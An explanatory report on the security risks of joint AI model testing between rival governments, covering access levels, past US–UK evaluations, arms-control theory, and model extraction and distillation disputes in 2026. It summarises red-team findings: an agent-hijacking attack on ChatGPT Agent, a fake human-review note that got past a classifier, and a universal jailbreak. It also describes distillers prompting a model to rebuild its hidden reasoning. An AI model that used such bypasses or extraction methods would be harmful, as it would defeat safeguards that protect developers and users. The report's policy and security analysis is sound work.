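# Intelligence and counterintelligence concerns about joint AI testing between rival states

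## What is joint AI testing, and what are testers given?

In joint AI testing, two or more governments examine artificial intelligence models together, usually to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or do other serious harm. Testers with only an ordinary customer's access can miss much of what a model can do, so a useful test requires access to unreleased versions, versions without their safeguards and the developer's own notes on known weaknesses. The same access would help someone copy the model, attack it or measure a rival country's progress. Close allies have often accepted that risk, but it is the main objection to joint testing between the United States and China.

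### Models, weights and evaluations

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It works a short piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece and then usually picking one partly at random. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer (the company or laboratory building the model) adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so many developers keep the file on their own servers and offer only query access, which is permission to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and test these open-weight models.

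AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models. The British one, UK AISI, examines models for potential cyber, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, and weak safeguards. The American one, US AISI, sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards. In 2025, the British body became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

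A safety evaluation can be as simple as a multiple-choice exam. In other evaluations, an expert watches the model at work, or testers try to get past its safeguards as an attacker would, which is called red teaming. Many of the more revealing tests treat the model as an agent. The testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software runs the command on an isolated computer and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of turns. In the American cyber tests of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, the task was to break into a practice system and recover a hidden piece of text within 100 messages.

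A model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 45% of 40 such challenges when a success in any of ten attempts counted, and 35% on average in a single attempt. The early version they received had trouble using its tools, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a test with poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, and the disclosure list in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* includes the exact system, the tools, the elicitation methods and the resources available.

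### Levels of access

Access comes in degrees. The order here is a rough one, since a developer can grant one kind without the others.

A tester with an ordinary public account can study the released product with all its safeguards on, which is enough to find many faults. But when the model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. The company may also close an account that sends too many hostile requests. With query access before release, testers can report problems in time for the developer to fix them before launch, but they also learn what the company is about to release.

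A model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have carried out the request, so testers can learn more from versions with the safeguards removed. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" variant lacks the trained refusals, so its answers are a much better guide to what the model could do for someone who got past them.

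Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read it may see whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge or because it made a slip, and whether it wrote that the task looked like a test. The chain of thought is not necessarily a full record of how the model reached its answer, but it gives testers much more information than the answer alone.

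Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. It lets the tester check how easily more training would remove the safeguards or bring out an ability that prompting had missed. This matters most for a model whose weights might leak or whose developer plans to publish them, because anyone who obtained the weights could fine-tune the model too.

Internal documents, such as design notes, lists of known weaknesses and the exact rules on what the model should refuse, show testers where to look and can save weeks of guessing.

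Finally, testers may be given the model's weights. They can then run any test unobserved, fine-tune the model as they like, and study the internal calculations behind an answer. They can also keep a copy. A developer can shut off query access when a test ends, but it has no way to be sure that testers have given up every copy of the weights.

On 12 September 2025, two companies described in some detail where on this scale they put government testers, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

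| Kind of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | CAISI: early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. UK AISI: prototypes of safeguards | Both institutes: prototypes of safeguards, including classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Safeguards removed | UK AISI: helpful-only variants; some protections and account bans switched off | Both: a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully guarded |
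| Reasoning | UK AISI: the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse | No chain of thought mentioned; live scores from the classifiers |
| Fine-tuning | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Internal documents | UK AISI: policy guidance on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Both: safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content rules |
| Weights | None mentioned | None mentioned |

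The gaps in the table do not prove that the companies refused anything. But OpenAI counts this work among "some of the deepest public-private collaborations" on evaluating real systems, so it would probably have mentioned sharing its weights if it had done so. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, but OpenAI does not mention giving it the main model's chain of thought.

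The access helped testers find vulnerabilities. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the special conditions.

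Anthropic's testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past an early classifier. Another of their attacks, a "universal jailbreak" (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests), led Anthropic to redesign its defences instead of fixing only that weakness.

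These are the companies' own accounts of partnerships they wanted to continue, so they are unlikely to include the failures. The governments did support the accounts. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both companies, and UK AISI directed its readers to the two posts. The companies also state that access depends on trust. Anthropic writes of documents for "trusted government red-teamers" and OpenAI of working with "allied governments". Neither company explains what it would offer a government that was neither trusted nor allied.

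### Three forms of joint testing

Governments can test together by sharing access to one model, sharing their tests, or running the same tests separately and comparing results. Each method gives the other country something different.

The United States and Britain shared access to a model twice in late 2024. Earlier that year, US AISI had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST named UK AISI as its close partner in suggesting improvements to the companies. The first model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Staff of both institutes had limited time with it before the launch. They tried their tests on a small development set of tasks,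 used the results to find and correct faults in their own set-up, and then ran the full set. In their technical report on the model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe helping each other with methods and interpretation. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

The American and British institutes did much of their "joint" testing separately. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" in four areas: biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. For cyber skills, the Americans used 40 public challenges, and the model solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best older model they tested. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and the new model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, compared with 29%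 for the best older one. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, and the tasks differed, so the two results do not really conflict. But a government that had seen only the American result would have formed a different impression of the model from one that had seen only the British result. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings at all, though it may still have shared them with its American colleagues.

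The December test of o1 followed the same pattern but left out the part on safeguards. OpenAI supplied a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. That version solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. A government would want to know about such a result before a launch, as would a rival government.

Governments can share tests without sharing models, because each can run the tests on whatever models it has access to. UK AISI announced an open-source evaluations platform in 2024, and the American team used Inspect, the British institute's framework, to build its version of the public cyber challenges for testing o1. A common framework makes results easier to compare and saves each institute from writing the same software, but it does not help testers get access from developers.

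In the third form, governments run identical tests in parallel. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did this in October and November 2024, in a pilot for the Network, a group of government AI institutes founded that November. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so none of them needed special access. NIST reports that their experts met weekly while each institute ran three public benchmarks, one of which covers fourteen languages. The participants knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but they went ahead because they wanted to learn how to test jointly rather than to find out more about Llama. Because the model and questions were public, there was very little to steal, but governments could also learn little about the unreleased models that worry them most.

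All of these exercises were between friendly governments. News searches in early December 2026 found no report of joint testing by the American and Chinese governments. The steps they have announced are a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), and "joint guardrails" that President Trump did not explain (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

### Spies and targets

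Intelligence collection means gathering information about another state, openly or in secret, for one's own government. Counterintelligence means detecting and blocking other states' efforts to do the same. A joint test gives every participant reason to do both. The side that supplies the model exposes the model's abilities and weaknesses to the testers. The testers expose their questions and elicitation techniques, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every prompt they send. If the two sides take turns testing each other's models, each could spy on the other and be spied on in both rounds.

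It is also not always easy to tell a tester from an intelligence service. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) helped US AISI with the cyber part of the test. They and colleagues from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body, read transcripts of the model's attempts. US AISI and UK AISI asked them how realistic the challenges were and how the model's strengths might carry over to real operations. The NSA was a sensible choice because its experts know how real intrusions work, but it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American government systems. A Chinese developer that admitted American testers would have to assume that the NSA might read the transcripts, and an American developer that admitted Chinese testers would have to assume the same of China's intelligence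 services.

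## Why can a test that reassures a rival also help it?

A government that tests a rival's model wants to confirm something specific, for instance that the model won't help anyone make a nerve agent. But the access that lets testers confirm this also shows them other things. Arms control negotiators have struggled with the same difficulty for a century, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman turned it into a formal theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites their argument in support of a common objection to arms control.

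### Transparency against security

Arming is expensive, so two states would both be better off if they agreed on the same outcome without it. Scholars usually explain the rarity of such agreements by each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state could end the suspicion by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. They ask why states refuse, including some with nothing to hide.

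In the model, state A wants to stop state B from building up its arms. In each round of bargaining, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can still secretly invest in arms. The investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A learns of it at once, because a newly armed B wants better terms. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B is open to monitoring than if A has only its own spies and satellites. There are no false alarms.

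The crucial assumption is that openness can also affect how a war or an arms race would turn out. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it has no banned weapons may leave knowing how to attack it. In the model, opening up never improves B's prospects in a conflict and never worsens A's.

B will keep its promise only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, the condition is:

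[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and A can offer B up to S as a reward for compliance. G is what B would gain from being armed instead of facing punishment. The left side is the chance that A discovers cheating in a given round, multiplied by the reward B would then lose. The right side is B's expected gain from one round of cheating.

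Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success and costs 0.2, and that S is 2. If G is 10, A must be able to detect about a third of failed attempts. A more decisive forbidden weapon requires closer inspection. If G is 20, A must be able to detect almost nine in ten failed attempts.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes A can meet it through its own intelligence gathering, without inspectors. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, and the agreement must also meet a security requirement. A must not learn so much from the inspections that it would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. A promise not to exploit it would not be enough, because B has no way to enforce the promise.

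Put simply, an agreement must allow enough access to detect cheating, but no more than each side can safely give. If detecting cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement will work, even when both states would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their main results still hold in an online appendix where both states arm and monitor each other, which is closer to two governments testing each other's models.

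### Two agreements about AI

If the United States and China agreed that any chatbot their companies offer to the public must refuse to help make nerve agents, testers would need only query access to the released products to check compliance. They would send each chatbot a few thousand requests, using several languages and the usual tricks for getting past safeguards, and count the failures. A developer could cheat by giving the testers a specially prepared version. This is a general problem, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a policy goal in its own right. In this case, though, the testers could repeat some requests from ordinary accounts and compare the answers. They would learn little that a determined customer couldn't, and both governments could probably tolerate more access than this test needs, such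 as a week of queries before release.

Two rival states might agree not to build any model that can break into a power grid's computers unaided, even one that never leaves the laboratory. To check this, testers would need a version of the model without safeguards, and they would ask to fine-tune it in case the developer had trained it to do badly. They would also have to inspect the developer's computers to make sure it wasn't hiding a better model. By then they would have measured the host's best offensive tool and seen where the company keeps its most valuable files. Neither government is likely to allow so much access, but light checks wouldn't be enough, because a secret ability to shut down a rival's grid would be a large advantage. The least access that would reassure the two sides is therefore more than either is likely to grant, and a compromise would leave both exposed without reassuring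 either.

These limits can also loosen. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to reduce the need for inspectors. A trusted third party could in principle report only on compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, similarly argues for new technical tools that would let states and firms prove compliance without exposing their secrets.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating may rise during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, and deterring it requires closer monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring takes half the resources. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not what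 inspectors might learn, so the example doesn't estimate how much access a country could safely allow.

### Does a theory about weapons fit commercial AI?

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers' forces between the world wars and the superpowers' Cold War arsenals. But an AI model may be a commercial product with millions of users, which changes the problem in several ways.

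How much an inspection gives away depends on which other secrets are kept alongside the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between reassuring a rival and helping it to be mild where civilian firms own the sites, play no part in national security and operate in a country with a free press. By that standard, testing a chatbot at a private company should be much safer than inspecting a missile factory. But not every AI test meets those conditions. The NSA helped with the American cyber tests of o1, so the testers may hold some of the sensitive knowledge.

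Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are less optimistic about technologies with both civilian and military uses. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart, and when armies and businesses use the technology widely, that access reveals more about other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They examined 24 armament technologies and found five that were in the zone for at least part of their history, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology. Of the five, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

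Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. An inspector might have to see the inner workings of a system to know whether it was military, and that could expose trade secrets as well as military ones. By this argument, commercial success makes close inspection riskier. This is a forecast, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies, and it concerns limits on military AI. It therefore fits the power-grid agreement well but the chatbot agreement poorly. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. The chatbot agreement manages behaviour, but a government may discover a violation only after the harm is done.

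Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never helps the state that submits to it, reasoning that the state would already have disclosed anything it would benefit from disclosing. That makes sense for a count of missiles, but AI testers can find faults that the developer didn't know about, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. A host that expects such help has a reason to accept more access than the theory predicts. That reason is weaker between rivals, since a tester who found a useful flaw might not report it.

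A joint test doesn't have to check whether anyone is keeping a promise. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 together, they had not agreed to limits on anyone's models, so there was no cheating to detect and the testers needed no minimum level of access. Rivals could begin with similar tests, and would only need to decide whether each test was worth the information it exposed.

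A refusal to test together is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off was the obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be open to a deal before it matters whether they can verify one without spying. Vaynman's later work also considers domestic politics. Her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, links arms control to the uncertainty that follows changes of leadership or social unrest.

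### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk?

Coe and Vaynman's theory can't tell a government which secrets an AI test would expose. In April 2025, a group of 22 researchers tried to work this out for four kinds of technical cooperation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, and a state that wanted those gains for itself would not want to share them.
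- **Helping a rival catch up.** The less advanced side may gain more from the shared knowledge or resources.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** Estimating how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, for example, may require details of a country's own networks.
- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in a shared system or misuse shared computers.

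They then rate each kind of cooperation against each risk:

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
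| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means research into how to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written standards and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software.

Protocols rank as the safest because the parties mostly write down what they all already know. Verification also ranks well because it checks a specific claim, such as that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset, and the parties can agree in advance to check only facts they are willing to share. An evaluation is meant to discover something new, so nobody can be sure beforehand what it will reveal.

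A rival can also use the testers' elicitation techniques to get more out of its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. A test that measures a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability track their progress. Tests for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. A joint exercise may also give the partner privileged access to the model and the test systems.

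Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals focus on evaluations that don't have these problems. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content requires no weapons expertise, and sharing better methods for testing harmless abilities reveals little sensitive information. Rivals could also study how to make tests more reliable, for example by checking whether the questions had appeared in a model's training data, or work on the basic science of evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues also have few concerns about general testing software such as Inspect, or about tests of the systems that monitor and control a model. They see a particular benefit in testing models in many languages, where countries need one another's expertise.

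The exceptions help explain why other experts can put evaluations near the start. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends beginning with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results. The two proposals are compatible if the first evaluations concern bias or reliability, but Bucknall and colleagues would expect more trouble if they concern cyberattacks. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues rate no risk above moderate and do not advise governments to avoid the two riskier areas.

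All of this rests on expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues support each rating with examples, but they call the assessment preliminary and give no probabilities or costs. They mainly rate cooperation on research and methods, which can be much safer than a live test. For evaluations, their rating of the openings for harm covers both writing a benchmark together and giving a rival access to a model. They acknowledge that giving access is riskier, although they think a rival would be unlikely to do harm completely undetected.

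They also leave the specific benefits of cooperation for future work. Agreeing on definitions may be very safe, but a government may learn nothing from it about a rival's unreleased models. A "moderate" risk of exposing information might mean leaking some test questions or leaking a working method for attacking a power station.

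## How much of a model can be copied by asking it questions?

A foreign tester who can only query a model can still keep its answers. In model extraction, someone uses those answers to infer the model's properties or weights. In distillation, they use the answers to train a different model, which gains some of the same abilities but has its own weights. Extraction has recovered only small pieces of commercial models. Distillation works well enough that it became the subject of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments in 2026.

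### Working out the weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted a mathematical equivalent of the last layer from language models that OpenAI was selling at the time. They relied on the way a language model calculates its probabilities. A model first condenses everything it has read into a list of h numbers, and h is the model's width. Its last layer, a grid of weights W, then turns that list into a score for every token (short piece of text) in the vocabulary:

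scores = W × (the h internal numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. It produces 32,000 scores at a time, but every list of scores is a mixture of the same 8,192 patterns, much as every colour on a screen is a mixture of three lights. If someone collects the scores for thousands of random prompts, the first 8,192 lists each add new information, and any further list is a combination of earlier ones. They can therefore find the width by counting the lists that add information.

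The same lists reveal the last layer, though not in its original form. Many versions of W would produce identical scores if the rest of the model changed to match, and an outsider can't tell which version the developer has.

Commercial services didn't give customers full lists of scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to work out the missing scores, which took far more queries than getting full lists would have. With OpenAI's permission, they found the width of a small model called ada (1,024) for about $1 and its last layer for about $4. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers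 of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do so.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 262 million in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer simple multiplication, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had taken. The width is a little more informative because it roughly indicates a model's total size, which many companies keep secret. OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Searches in early December 2026 found no later study that had recovered more layers of a commercial model. The newer extraction results concern a model's hidden reasoning instead of its weights.

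There is therefore little evidence that testers could reconstruct a model's weights through queries. A developer should still avoid giving testers full lists of scores. With such lists, Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 queries to find the width of a model 2,048 numbers wide, fewer than even a modest test sends. Most tests need only the model's text, so withholding the scores would mainly harm tests that measure how confident a model is in its answers.

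### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, a developer chooses the abilities it wants, sends a stronger model, the teacher, many prompts that call on them, and collects the answers. It throws out bad answers, such as computer code that doesn't run, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token. Each time the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote, the training adjusts the student's weights slightly. Eventually the student answers new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would. Leading laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The current dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

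Unlike a plain answer, the teacher model's reasoning shows the student model intermediate steps, including checks and abandoned attempts, that it can reuse on other problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found students learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. The Anthropic scores show how much more a student gains from full reasoning than from summaries, but measuring either student's total gain would also require its score before training.

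A student model can use a stronger model's grades to improve on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned high grades. Most code can be graded automatically, but a legal memo needs a judge. A strong model with a marking scheme can do that job, and the student can then learn from good answers that the stronger model would never have written. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader in this way. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced reasoning to train on even though the original reasoning was hidden.

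A student model gains little in areas the prompts didn't cover. It doesn't acquire the teacher's weights or design, and its developer doesn't learn how to build the teacher's successor. Distillation also requires a capable model to start from and, at large scale, advanced chips. The student may not learn to refuse dangerous requests, since its developer is collecting useful answers, not refusals. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for concern, although a developer can add its own safeguards after distilling.

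### The accusations of 2026

Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

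In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September, the company published figures attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July and more than 23 million to Moonshot (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The periods overlap, so Alibaba's two totals cannot be added together.

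That summer, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions, CTV News reported. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a formal advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

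China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang's request for comment on the June accusation, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters about Kimi K3.

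Some Americans were also sceptical. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI. But in 2026 he wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, CTV News reported.

The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. How much the Chinese models depend on this copying is much less clear. The published figures come from accusers who compete with the accused or are in a wider contest with their government, and EconoTimes points out that the figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The agencies' advisory also lists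 Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't undermine the whole case.

The companies' defences seem to have worked better than diplomacy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence, that the amount of data harvested fell by roughly 90 to 99%. The company closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. Both companies were measuring their own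 defences. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a copier can still buy conversations that other customers have had with a model, which is harder to stop.

The dispute has not ended official contact. On 20 September, less than two weeks after the advisory, Bessent announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

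### How large is a test compared with a campaign?

Governments rarely publish how many queries an evaluation uses, but the settings of the American cyber test of OpenAI's o1 give an upper limit for that test. It had 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt, or 40,000 messages at most. A full evaluation covers several areas, so the table also includes a hypothetical test ten times as large. The token figures assume 1,000 tokens per exchange, consistent with the agencies' description of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. A model that reasons at length could produce several times as many tokens.

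| Test or reported campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 1,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber test of o1, upper limit | 40,000 | 40 million |
| Invented test, ten times as large | 400,000 | 400 million |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 150 million |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12.1 billion |
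| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion |

The MiniMax campaign was at least 325 times the size of the cyber test, and Alibaba's was more than 3,700 times the size. In July, DeepSeek's accounts were sending as many exchanges in a little over an hour as the whole cyber test could have used. A company that can collect exchanges on this scale has little need to smuggle training data out of a joint test, though the new defences may make such campaigns harder to repeat.

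However, DeepSeek's February total is smaller than the invented test, so a large evaluation could produce as much text as a small campaign. That text would be much less useful, because the cyber test repeated the same 40 tasks, while Anthropic describes distillers generating tens of thousands of different ones. At the success rates the two institutes reported, o1 produced about 140 successful runs, covering 18 challenges. A rival could learn something from these runs, but hardly enough to copy the model's general ability.

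### When would a small test still matter?

The comparison assumes that testers receive the same kind of answers as customers. Government testers often also receive material that nobody can buy, and a small amount of it could be more useful than a large number of ordinary answers.

If a model's safeguards have been removed, a few hundred of its answers about breaking into networks or growing pathogens would add little to the general ability of another model trained on them. But they might teach that model a narrow and dangerous skill, and human specialists could use the answers directly, without training a model. Rivals probably want this material. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models.

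Visible reasoning is another case, and recent defences have made it more important. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens after it tightened its controls. The reasoning from a test would have added almost nothing when full reasoning was easy to extract through fake accounts. Now that it is scarce, a laboratory that already has a strong student model to train could be attracted by up to 40,000 steps of reasoning from a new model.

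A test before release would also give the testers' country a head start of days or weeks over anyone waiting to buy access. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that distillers highly value the latest version. A restricted model may never be released publicly, so the test could be the only legitimate way to get access to it. Distillers seem to have had less success with the strongest models so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one misuse case involving the company's Fable or Mythos classes, a case of distillation.

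### What would limits on testers cost?

A developer could cap the number of queries, which is much easier to enforce on a few known testers than on a network of 20,000 fake accounts. But a tight cap makes a model look weaker than it is. The Americans credited o1 with solving about 45% of the challenges when it had ten attempts at each, but would have credited it with about 35% if it had only one. Testers also need spare queries to fix faults in their own software, and red teams need many tries to refine an attack. A cap on the number of different tasks would interfere less with testing, because a benchmark can repeat a few tasks while a copier needs variety. Neither cap would help much if a few hundred answers were themselves worth stealing.

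Logging is easy for the developer, and it discourages testers from asking questions unrelated to the test. Automatic checks on the logs would be less reliable. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts concentrated on a few abilities as a sign of copying, and a benchmark can produce much the same pattern. The developer would therefore have to exempt the testers from automatic blocking and have people review their traffic instead. Logs also give the developer a copy of the questions, which a government may consider more sensitive than the answers.

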